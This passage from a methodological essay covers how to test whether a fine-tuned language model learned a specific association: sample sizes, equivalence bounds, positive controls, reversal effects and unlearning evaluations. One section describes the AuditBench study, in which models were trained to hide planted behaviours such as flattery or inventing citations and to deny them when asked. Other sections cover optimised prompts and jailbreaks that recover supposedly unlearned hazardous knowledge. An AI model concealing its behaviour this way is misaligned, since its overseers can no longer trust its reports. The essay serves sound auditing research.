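Hydrologists reason in much the same way when they use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of records. Forecasting a model's behaviour this way assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that future prompts resemble the ones tested. A forecast based on direct questions therefore does not cover a user who pastes in the opening of the original training text.

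### When a model can guess the answer

All of this assumes that a model without the association would never name Kelling. If such a model could guess the name, testers have to compare two rates that are both above zero, which takes many more answers.

Suppose that the reference model guesses the right town in 3% of its answers, and that the testers want to be able to notice if the fine-tuned model gets it right in 8%. The standard approximation for the number of independent answers needed from each model is

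n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The test then needs about 320 answers per model. With 25 answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, it needs about 2,600 answers per model, spread over 105 prompts. A higher guessing rate also increases the number needed. In a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, detecting a rise of five percentage points takes about 1,250 independent answers per model.

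Testers need less data if they give both models the same prompts, because they can then compare the models prompt by prompt, and differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out.

Many published comparisons use far fewer answers than this. Żatuchin simulated studies that put one prompt to one model under two conditions and compare the number of brands named. The measure of effect was Cliff's δ, the probability that a random answer from one condition has the higher count minus the probability that it has the lower one. For a δ of 0.474, conventionally a large effect, five answers per condition gave a standard rank test a power of only 15–19%, and ten gave 43–63%. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 answers per condition for an effect of that size and at least 30 for a medium effect. With three answers per condition, the test could not reach significance whatever the data.

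Several published audits of brand recommendations used five answers per prompt. In such a study, a finding of no difference on a single prompt would be close to worthless.

These power figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version recommended fixed numbers of repetitions, but the analysis code's synthetic data generator had produced part of the data behind them. Żatuchin withdrew the recommendations and now advises researchers to run a small pilot study and calculate the number of repetitions from the variation they find. That advice suits the testers too, although they won't learn much about variation from a pilot with no hits.

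Small samples also produce false positives. Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration of a coding system scored 0.054 points higher than another, partly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three repetitions per configuration, the overall difference was 0.0035, with an interval that included zero, and the lead on that task had vanished. In a test of whether a model has learned Mira Voss's home town, a single lucky prompt could similarly make it look as if the model had learned the association.

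### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of "Kelling" after a given prompt from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Despite this ten-thousandfold increase, testers would need about 300,000 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing the town's name even once. If they can read the log-probability, they can measure the increase by running the prompt once through the original model and once through the fine-tuned one.

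Reading the log-probability removes the randomness of sampling but leaves the variation between prompts. Each of the 40 prompts gives one number, the change in the town's log-probability from the reference model to the fine-tuned one. Suppose testers subtract the change for the same town when the prompts name other people, and the 40 differences average zero with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the average is then 1.2/√40, or about 0.19, so the testers could rule out, at the 95% level, a typical increase in probability by a factor of more than about 1.4. For an answer this rare, no realistic number of sampled answers could rule out so small an increase.

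A yes-or-no score can miss an effect that a graded score detects. In an experiment on a different question, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal computations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer every time, so its answers carried no information. But the confidence it stated in each answer tended to be lower when its computations had been altered. Given one altered and one unaltered run, picking the one with lower confidence would identify the altered run 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model wrote this confidence in its response, so it isn't a log-probability, but both have the same advantage of being graded.

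Log-probability scoring, however, covers only the wording that testers choose to score. The model might answer "in Kelling", "a small town called Kelling" or "near the harbour at Kelling", and the probability that an answer mentions the town is the sum of the probabilities of all such answers. A model may also name the town only after several sentences of reasoning, in which case the probability of "Kelling" as the first word is a poor measure of how likely the answer is to mention it. Sampling whole answers can detect the town in all of these cases.

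An average over prompts can also hide an exception. If one prompt in 50 elicits the town and the other 49 show no change, the average will barely move, so testers should look at the highest values as well as the average.

The sampling settings can make the two methods differ in the other direction. At a temperature of 0.3, a token that is 20 times less likely than the most likely token in the model's own probabilities becomes about 22,000 times less likely in the sampled text. Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which, as Żatuchin explains, keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 95%, a token with a probability of 3% can fall outside the set, and then it will never appear, however many answers are sampled. Testers who want to know what the weights contain should sample at a temperature of 1 without nucleus sampling, or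 read the probabilities directly. If they want to know what users will see, they should use the settings that users get.

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of arbitrary answers, so their testers have only samples.

### Stating how large an effect could remain

A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two things, so a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, though people often report it as if it did. There are two more useful ways to report such a result, and both start with the standard error of the measured difference.

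The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study's design would detect with a given power. For 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms, it is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 and the 0.84 in the formula above. Testers can estimate it before they collect any answers and use it to compare designs. Jarmak cites an example from Miller (2024) in which taking more responses per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. This works when answers to the same question vary a lot. When the variation is mostly between prompts, as when only a few paraphrases elicit the association, only more prompts will help.

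An equivalence test checks whether the results are incompatible with an effect of at least some size, called the margin, rather than whether they are compatible with no effect. Testers run two one-sided tests, one against an effect at or above the margin and one against an effect at or below its negative. If both reject, the true effect probably lies between those two values. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between them. Testers who care only about an increase can run the first test alone.

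To see how the two measures differ, suppose that the fine-tuned model and the reference model each name the town in 10 out of 320 independent answers. The difference is zero, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is 3.9 points, so the study had a good chance of detecting a rise of that size. The results support a stronger conclusion because they exclude a rise of 2.3 points or more. If the fine-tuned model had scored slightly higher than the reference by chance, the excluded range would have started at a higher value, even with the same design.

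Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use both measures in a study of language models that grade research proposals. To find out why a new version of a model gives different scores from the old one, they tested whether giving both versions the same facts would narrow the gap. Across 128 proposals, the gap narrowed by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. The data excluded effects of 0.143 or more, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.142. In another test, with only 33 proposals, the estimate was −0.082, but the data excluded only effects larger than 0.427. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. Zhang and Yang treat the first as an informative null result and the second as inconclusive, because the second test could not exclude an effect of 0.4, which would have been worth knowing about.

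A strict equivalence test needs a margin that the researchers chose beforehand as the smallest effect that would matter to them. Zhang and Yang calculated theirs from the data, so they call their results exclusion bounds and do not claim that the versions are equivalent. Many reports of null results miss this distinction. Readers can still use an exclusion bound to decide for themselves whether the effects it does not rule out are small enough to ignore.

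Ferrara also reports that the models' answers picked out the altered run in 50.07% of 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs. At the tightest margin the data support, the equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

That is a very tight bound, perhaps partly because the answers hardly varied. If the models had answered yes or no at random with equal probability, the standard error for this many pairs would have been about 0.33 points, and the bound would have been at least about 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. The bound is therefore good evidence that the answers contained almost no information about the change, but it is not evidence that the models contained none. Ferrara found that information in one model's stated confidence and, using a simple classifier, in the internal states of two models.

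The same caution applies to an exclusion bound on how often the model names Kelling. To interpret it, testers need results from models that have learned such an association.

### Testing the battery on a known association

Positive controls are such models. Suppose testers plant 20 associations between other invented people and towns, and the battery detects 16. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a wide 95% interval of about 56% to 94%. The interval would be wider if all 20 came from one fine-tuning run, because whatever made that run succeed or fail would affect them all.

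Before they start, testers need to choose a rule for what counts as detection, such as a hit rate that exceeds the reference model's by a set amount. They should also test the rule on models without the association, since a rule that is too lenient will detect associations that aren't there.

How far a null result should lower the odds depends on the probability of a miss, which is 20% here. Testers who thought the association was as likely as not before the null result should now give it a probability of about 17%. Those who began at 90% should still think it is probably there, with a probability of 64%. Across the interval for the sensitivity, that 64% could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The test would need a sensitivity of 99.4% to bring it down to 5%.

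A sensitivity that high is hard to demonstrate. The zero-hit bound applies to misses as well as hits, so a battery that detects 59 out of 59 planted associations has a sensitivity of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Showing 99.4% this way would take about 510 planted associations with no misses. When the starting probability is high, a null result from questions alone will rarely be enough to bring it down to a low one.

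Ferrara's study includes a simple positive control. A version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned to report changes to its own computation, was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs, even though the kinds of change were absent from its training. The questions and scoring can therefore register a correct report, but they might still miss a faint ability that a model had picked up without being trained for it.

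A control also has to use the same test as the null result it supports. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, studied how well Llama-2-7B learns a task from examples in its prompt. They fine-tuned the model to make its attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws on) respond as strongly as possible to a change in the examples. Their measure of this response rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost its mathematical maximum. But on a set of question-answering tasks, the model did no better with correct examples than with mismatched ones.

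Such a null result could mean that the tasks were too hard to reveal any learning from examples. He and Hu therefore tested the original model on an easier task, sorting items into two classes with arbitrary labels. Over 480 trials, it was right 66.9% of the time when the examples had the correct labels and 36.3% of the time when the labels were swapped, a gap of 30.6 points (interval 23.1 to 37.9). The fine-tuned versions also showed a clear gap on this task.

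This rules out the objection that no behavioural test of this general kind could have worked. He and Hu acknowledge that it does not validate the question-answering tasks, on which every version they tested had a gap near zero. If a test has never given a positive result in any model, its sensitivity is unknown, even if a similar but easier test works well. The testers would therefore need to run the battery itself on the planted associations, changing only the names in the 40 prompts and keeping the same sampling settings and scoring rule.

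### Whether planted associations resemble natural ones

The 80% is the test's sensitivity to planted associations. It applies to Mira Voss only if any link the model has learned between her and Kelling is about as easy to elicit as the planted ones.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Testers who plant an association usually want to make sure the model learns it, so they write many varied texts and train on them last. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, facts taught through varied examples were far easier to bring out afterwards than facts taught through a repeated statement. A control planted with varied texts would have greatly overstated how well their questions could detect facts taught by repetition. Later training matters too, because the failures to bring out the repeated facts appeared after the models had gone on to learn other facts.

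So the planted texts should match the suspected ones as closely as possible in number, variety and style, and should appear at the same stage of training. If the testers don't know what the suspected texts looked like, they can plant associations of several strengths, for example with one, four, 16 and 64 repetitions, and report the sensitivity for each. Kery's practice with snakes suggests using the weakest association that the testers would mind missing, just as it is safer to assume a small population when nobody knows its size.

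Researchers can also estimate sensitivity from natural associations, without planting any. In *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) developed a method for animal surveys in which nobody knows for certain which sites are occupied. It relies on repeated visits. If surveyors often miss a species at sites where they found it on another visit, they have probably missed it on every visit to some other sites. At 32 wetlands in Maryland, MacKenzie and colleagues estimated that American toads lived at 49% of the sites, although observers had recorded them at only about 34%. Observers rarely missed spring peepers, a kind of frog, and the estimate for them was 85%, against 83% recorded.

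Suppose the fine-tuning texts linked 200 people, including Mira Voss, to towns, and the testers split their prompts into two halves. Each half detects 60 links, 40 of which both halves detect. Each half therefore detects two thirds of the links the other detects, so its sensitivity is about 67%. The estimated number of learned links is 60 × 60 / 40, or 90. Together the halves detect 80 of these, so the whole battery's sensitivity is about 89%.

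The weakness of this estimate is that it treats all learned links as equally easy to detect. Links that are easy to detect tend to appear in both halves, which makes the battery look more sensitive than it is. If this kind of question never elicits a link, neither half will find it, and the calculation will count it among the 110 that the model did not learn. With planted associations, testers know how many there are to find, so they can count a link that never appears as a miss.

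## Which ways of asking must be tried before silence counts?

The 40 prompts about Mira Voss are all direct questions, so they can put an upper bound on the hit rate only for direct questions of that sort. The bound does not apply to multiple-choice questions or to prompts that give the opening words of a training text, because the sample contained neither.

Suppose that 90% of the prompts the testers care about are direct questions and the other 10% are of a kind they never tried. The overall hit rate is then

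0.9 × (rate for direct questions) + 0.1 × (rate for the untried kind)

If the testers asked the model 1,000 different direct questions and no answer named Kelling, the first term would be below 0.3%, but the second could still be as high as 10%. Another 10,000 direct questions would not lower that limit. If the testers also tried 30 prompts of the untried kind and got no hits, the limit on the overall rate would fall from about 10% to about 1%.

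### Direct and reversed questions

A direct question gives one item and asks for the other, as most users would. If the model answers "Kelling" and the reference model does not, the testers can stop there. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to decline such questions or may have learned the link in the opposite direction from the one the question uses.

The second problem, known as the reversal curse, is that a model can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on statements about invented celebrities. For 30 celebrities the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the tests used wordings kept out of training. Given a description,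 the largest model supplied the correct name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but 0.0% of the time if the name had come first. For the name-first celebrities, it could still supply the description from the name half the time.

They also looked for weaker evidence that the models had learned the association. For each name-first fact, they averaged the log-probability of the correct name over ten prompts containing the description, and did the same for a random wrong name. Across four model sizes with three training runs each, none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two names.

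The reported averages and p-values allow a rough estimate of what these tests could have missed. For the three runs of the largest model, the data rule out increases in the correct name's probability of more than about threefold, sevenfold and threefold. The test could have missed a doubling in any one run. But in 11 of the 12 runs the random name was on average more likely than the correct one, so the results show no sign of a small increase that the individual tests failed to detect.

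Berglund and colleagues tried other training settings, a larger dataset and extra facts stated in both orders, but none of these helped. They acknowledge that a negative result like theirs is hard to prove, because some setting they did not try might work. They also found that the models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so an inability to do the logic does not explain the failure.

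What a null result shows about Mira Voss depends on the order of the names in the training texts. "Mira Voss lives in Kelling" matches the order in the testers' questions. If the texts had instead said "Kelling's harbourmaster is Mira Voss", all 40 questions would have reversed the training order, and we would expect a null result even from a model that had learned the sentence perfectly.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a question by swapping its two items does not always produce a valid question. Thousands of people may live in Kelling, so a model asked "Who lives in Kelling?" is not wrong to name someone other than the woman in the texts. "Who is the harbourmaster of Kelling?" is a better test, provided the texts mention her job.

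Correct answers to reversed questions can also mislead, because the model may not have relied on reversing the fact alone. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the reversal failure on the celebrity data but found above-chance reversals when the facts belonged to a larger set of connected facts. The paper suggests that these other facts helped the model reach the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may accept "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it also learned that eagles have wings.

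A model may store the two directions of an association separately, rather than as one link that is harder to retrieve from one end. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to predict hidden parts of each statement can remove the reversal failure, but that the internal representations of a fact and its reverse stay far apart, as if the model had two separate entries. A null result in one direction may therefore be correct for that direction and irrelevant to the other.

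### Multiple choice

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models on the same celebrity facts, then tested each model with open-ended questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, in per cent. The open-ended score is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%.

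| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Name (reversed) | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description first | Description (reversed) | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

The result in the second row reverses the conclusion drawn from the open questions. This is probably because the answer options put the names in the prompt, so the model can start from each name and recall its description in the order it learned them. When Lin and colleagues had models write down the relevant fact before choosing, most of those facts began with a name.

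In the third row the error is reversed. These models could nearly always name the person when asked an open question, but did no better than chance when choosing from a list that included the right name. In one example, a model picked a wrong name and invented a matching fact to support it. A tester who used only multiple choice would have concluded that the models had learned nothing.

The second row also shows a limit of testing with log-probabilities. Berglund's team read them directly and found no trace of the reversed link in GPT-3, while other models trained on the same facts showed a link when given four options to choose from. A log-probability is far more precise than a count of answers, but it still measures only one answer after one kind of prompt.

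Testers must also decide how to score multiple-choice questions. They can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, compare the probabilities of the answers' full texts, or let the model write freely. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, studied unlearning, which means training a model further so that it stops giving certain answers. They put an optimised string of 100 tokens before questions on hazardous biology that a model had supposedly unlearned. The model got 53.9% right when judged by letters and 26.3% when judged by what it wrote. In other tests, the scoring method changed which unlearning technique looked more effective.

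The choice of wrong options also affects the result. Lampinen's team scored the text of four names after each description, and their fine-tuned model got almost none right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever the description, it always preferred names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence. For Mira Voss, the wrong towns should come from the same training texts as Kelling and should have appeared there about as often and in the same position.

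### Completing a training text

A model can produce some facts only when the prompt resembles the text it learned them from. This was true of the memorised biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment and of the invented capitals that Jang and colleagues' first model could complete in one format but not in another. Testers who have the training text should prompt the model with the opening of that text and let it continue, preferably without the markers that divide a chat into turns. Testers who don't have it can write openings in several likely styles, such as a local news item, a staff page or an obituary.

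The opening can give the answer away. After "The harbour at Kelling has a new master", any competent model will go on to mention the town. An opening that omits the name but describes a fishing port on a certain coast still narrows the choice. Running the same openings through the reference model shows how much of the success comes from the prompt.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can include a few solved examples, such as three other people and their towns, before the question about Mira Voss. Examples show the model what form of answer to give and may make it less likely to decline. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that giving five examples, or simply rewording the questions, could raise accuracy on the "unlearned" questions more than tenfold. Rewording made no significant difference in Calderon and colleagues'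 study of ordinary recall failures. Perhaps it matters more when someone has trained a model against answering particular questions.

Examples fail if the model can't infer what they have in common. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that at first needed explicit grammatical cues to determine which attribute of a subject to give. After fine-tuning on example-based prompts about some subjects, it could infer which attribute to give from examples alone, including for subjects left out of the fine-tuning. Writing the question out in every example is therefore safer than listing bare pairs of names and towns.

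Even with good examples, a null result can be false. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Yi-6B, an open model, fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks and attempts to recover it through context all failed, but a little retraining brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

The examples should not mention Kelling, because models tend to copy from the prompt. If all the example towns lie on the same coast, the reference model may also begin to guess Kelling.

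### Another language

Liu and colleagues recommend asking questions in other languages as a harder test of unlearning, a proposal discussed in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). The argument is that training against an answer usually happens in one language, often English, and may carry over imperfectly to others. If a developer taught the model in English not to reveal where people live, it might still answer a question in Portuguese.

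A null result is weaker evidence when the test is in a different language from the training text, since a link learned from a few English sentences may be harder to elicit in another language. Scoring also needs care, because a name's ending or script can change between languages.

### Tasks that need the link

An indirect task gives the model a chance to use the association without being asked for the town. The model might have to write a letter to Mira Voss with a plausible address, or decide which of two people a flood in Kelling would affect. Such tasks can reveal an association when the model refuses to answer a direct question. They are also often the natural way to test for a preference, which may show only when the model has to choose or recommend something.

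Tests that require a model to combine two facts are hard to interpret whether it passes or fails. *Omanic* found that a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them, so failure is weak evidence that it hasn't learned them. Success may come from a simpler pattern. Lampinen and colleagues trained a model on pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon" and tested whether it would conclude that all troff are yomp. The model did better than chance, but they point out that for some forms of argument, word association alone would favour the right conclusion.

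For the question of whether an association exists, a success of that kind still counts, unless the reference model has the same tendency.

### Judging a stated answer

The testers can also put the answer into the prompt, for example by asking "Mira Voss lives in Kelling. True or false?" In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this was the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. Davidson and colleagues found that a model can still judge an answer after it has lost the ability to produce it.

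Models are often biased towards answering "true", or towards any statement that sounds plausible, so a single judgement is weak evidence. As with log-probabilities, the testers need to compare the model's judgement of this pair with its judgements of statements that place Mira Voss in other towns and other people in Kelling. The testers can also use this method only to check links they already suspect, because they have to write the statements themselves.

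### Planted behaviours that models do not admit to

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison of ways to find something a model does not disclose. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either chats that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to admit to it when asked. This gave 56 models.

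An AI agent questioned each model without knowing what to look for and ended with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three additional tools worked best when a second model wrote large numbers of varied prompts for them:

- completing raw text without any chat format (58.0%)
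- having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%)
- supplying the first words of the model's answer (51.6%)

When the agent had to write the prompts for these tools itself, it did no better than with chat, at about 35%. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. A strategy can therefore be on the list without being properly tried, and a few cursory prompts may add nothing.

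Different strategies also revealed different behaviours. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The basic agent rarely detected it. When the model had to write the user's message, it often wrote one from a user who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An automatic tool that produces long test conversations found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for ordinary chat.

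The training method mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against admission. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against it. With text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, probably because text completion recreates the format of the documents. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

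These rates do not carry over directly to the Mira Voss case. The agent was searching for an unknown behaviour, which is harder than checking a named link, but it had ten guesses and could have found common faults such as flattery by luck. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. Still, the rates depended on the training method, so positive controls could mislead. A test battery that detects most associations planted through documents could miss most of those that a model picked up from chats.

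### Further fine-tuning as a way of asking

When prompts fail, testers can train the model a little more and ask again, but this training must not teach it the answers being tested. Deeb and Roger therefore trained and tested on different facts. They chose facts that a model had supposedly unlearned and that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrained the model on 628 of these facts in multiple-choice form and tested it on another 157. If unlearning had only hidden the facts, retraining on the first group might make the second accessible too.

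For facts from the model's original training, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had survived. The ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 75% and the unlearned one 66%, the ratio would be 88%, but only 82% of the advantage over guessing would have been recovered.

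Retraining did less well on the random names and birth years that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the ratio stayed below 35%, not far above chance. Mira Voss's town is also a fine-tuned fact, so this result matters here, but it is ambiguous. Retraining may have failed to bring the facts out, or unlearning may have erased them.

Feng and colleagues raise the main objection to fine-tuning a model to test what it knows, which is that the fine-tuning can teach it new information. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 questions from a set about fictitious authors that was written after the model's release. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had never seen those facts. Some of the gain may come from patterns in how the questions and wrong options were written. The set has ten questions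 per author, so unless each author's questions were all used for training or all held out, some may also come from what the model learned about the same author.

An optimised prompt may also supply answers that the model never learned. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers that one prompt-optimisation attack recovered. They then optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test, and the same string raised the accuracy of a model that had not memorised it from 39.9% to 53.8%.

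However, the calculation shows only how much information the string could carry, and some recoveries are hard to explain by injection. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 64.4% on hazardous-biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after. Retraining it on five examples from outside the unlearned material raised its score to 62.4%. Five unrelated examples could hardly have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions.

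This objection can be tested by giving the same retraining to a model that never had the association. Whatever the retraining injects, it should inject into both models, so only the difference between them counts as recovery. Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birth years. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on the held-out names. Guessing would give 25%, and the 31.2% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of several noisy scores from different training settings. In a related experiment, they taught a model the birth years and then hid some of them, which lowered accuracy on those to 35%. Retraining raised it to 83%. Injection can't account for that, because retraining brought the untaught model to only 31.2%.

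Comparison with a control can also reverse a conclusion. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a class of pictures with a control generator trained from scratch without that class. After retraining, every unlearned generator recovered the class more than the control did for photographs of faces, but less for handwritten digits. Any return of the digits was therefore not evidence that the unlearned generators had retained them.

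To use the method on Mira Voss, the testers could train the model to answer questions about 150 other people from the same fine-tuning texts, none of whom lives in Kelling, and then measure the log-probability of Kelling when the question names Voss. This retraining might teach any model that people in these texts live in small harbour towns, which would make Kelling more likely even if the model had not learned to associate it with her. A suitable control is a copy of the starting model, fine-tuned on the same texts without the ones about Voss and then retrained in the same way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the problem with a similar comparison, in which retraining on harmless data should not recover the target in a model that never had it.

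This control takes little compute for a small fine-tune, but nobody will repeat a large model's original training to test one fact. Testers then have to use invented facts that no model has seen, or an older model that predates the fact, as Feng and colleagues did.

Finding nothing after retraining still does not prove that the association is absent. Deeb and Roger note that if a model hides each fact in a separate place, retraining on some facts may not expose the others. Further training can also remove facts from a model's answers, as it did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, so testers should try several learning rates and confirm that the retraining reveals planted associations.

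### Estimating what remains untried

Ecologists who catalogue insects can estimate how many species they have missed from how many they have seen only once. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply this idea, known as Good–Turing estimation, to language models. Let n₁ be the number of items that turned up exactly once, n₂ the number that turned up twice, and so on. The expected number of new items in t times as many further queries is approximately

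U(t) = t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

Many items seen only once suggest that many more were just missed. When t is large, the terms become huge and the sum becomes unstable, so Li and colleagues use a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms.

Li and colleagues asked nine models 30,000 times each to list 20 mathematical theorems, and checked the names against reference sites. GPT-4o produced 702 distinct theorems, and the estimated total it knew was 1,189. GPT-3.5 produced more, 868, but repeated itself more, and its estimated total was only 1,064. The researchers summarise their results by saying that models typically express 20–50% of what they know, although seven of the nine expressed more than half of their estimated total on this task.

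Li and colleagues' estimates predicted held-out data well, but those tests extrapolated to at most three times as many queries, whereas the totals extrapolate to 100 times as many. The totals also depended on the prompt, since clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the estimates and the number of theorems seen. Each estimate therefore measures what one way of asking can eventually bring out, which may be less than what the model has learned.

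For associations, the testers could count how many prompts detect each link. Suppose the fine-tuning texts link 200 people to towns, and 40 prompts detect 90 of the links. Of these, 20 are detected by only one prompt, eight by two, three by three, and the other 59 by at least ten. The smoothed formula predicts that another 40 prompts of the same kind would find about 15 more links. If many prompts had detected nearly every one of the 90 links, the forecast would be close to zero, and there would be little point in writing more paraphrases.

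The formula can forecast zero further finds for one strategy even when many links remain undetected. Jang and colleagues' first model completed none of the invented capitals in list form. Because no item was seen exactly once, the formula would have predicted nothing more to find, yet the model could complete nearly all of the same facts when they were written as ordinary sentences.

Testers also cannot get round this by applying the formula to strategies instead of prompts. The formula assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as past ones, but researchers do not sample strategies from a distribution. They choose strategies that they have read about, that are easy to score, or that worked on an earlier model. Eight or nine strategies would also be a small sample, and similar strategies tend to fail together. Testers therefore cannot use the number of failed strategies to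 estimate how likely the next one is to succeed.

Testers can use positive controls to partly check whether they have tried enough strategies. They run every strategy on the planted associations and count how many each one finds that the others miss. A strategy that finds no additional associations may be redundant. If a strategy added late still finds several new ones, the testers should expect that strategies they haven't thought of would find more.

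### A minimum battery

The following list is for testers who suspect a particular link between two items, and it is a judgement based on the experiments above. Testers should also give each prompt to the reference model and, with the names changed, to the positive controls.

| Strategy | Minimum version | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Varied questions starting from the person | Closest to ordinary use |
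| Reversed question | Questions starting from the town, with enough detail to have one answer | The model may have learned the link in only one direction |
| Multiple choice | Both directions, options shuffled, scored by letter and by text | It brought out name-first facts that open reversed questions missed |
| Completion | Openings from the training text or close imitations, outside the chat format | Some links respond only to the format that taught them |
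| Examples | About five solved questions on other people | They raised accuracy sharply on supposedly unlearned facts |
| Another language | Direct questions in at least one language | Training against an answer may not carry over |
| Indirect task | Two or three tasks that need the town | They can get round refusals and reveal preferences |
| Stated answer | True-or-false judgements, with mismatched towns and people | Models can often recognise an answer they do not produce |
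| Further fine-tuning | Retraining on other pairs, with a never-taught control | It recovered facts that prompts did not |

For strategies that let the model answer in its own words, 59 different prompts with one answer each are enough to rule out a hit rate above 5% within that strategy, if the model could not guess the town. Six such strategies need 354 answers, about a third of the number the testers collected with 40 paraphrases. Unless the testers can read the model's probabilities, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions need more answers, because guesses are so often right.

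Running more tests also produces more false alarms. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, a model without the association would test positive at least once in about 37% of studies. If a single strategy shows a small effect, the testers should repeat it with fresh prompts before concluding that the model has learned the association.

Many commercial models allow neither fine-tuning nor access to probabilities, and some accept only chat. People testing these models can use perhaps six or seven of the nine strategies, and a null result from those is evidence only against associations that a chat prompt can elicit.

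## When does a signal in the weights point to this association and not to fine-tuning in general?

Testers who have a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can search the weight difference for the link between Mira Voss and Kelling without prompting the model. But fine-tuning always changes the weights, whatever the texts were about, so the testers need to know what the difference would have looked like if the model had not learned the link.

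The size of the difference in the weights is a poor guide to what fine-tuning taught a model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained a small open model to prefer harmful answers in some runs and unhelpful answers in others. In a pilot study of six runs, the size of the LoRA update grew steadily with the number of training steps but did not indicate which preference the run had taught.

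Like the size of a weight change, its structure doesn't prove that the model learned this particular association. A LoRA update consists of a few strong directions whatever the model is trained on, because the method limits the update's rank. Learning something meaningless can also produce structure. A large network can memorise randomly assigned labels, and it has to change its weights in an organised way to do so.

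### What each control rules out

Suppose the testers have a score meant to measure how strongly a weight difference links Mira Voss to Kelling. As controls, they can calculate the same score for weight differences that do not contain the link. Each kind of control rules out a different explanation for a high score.

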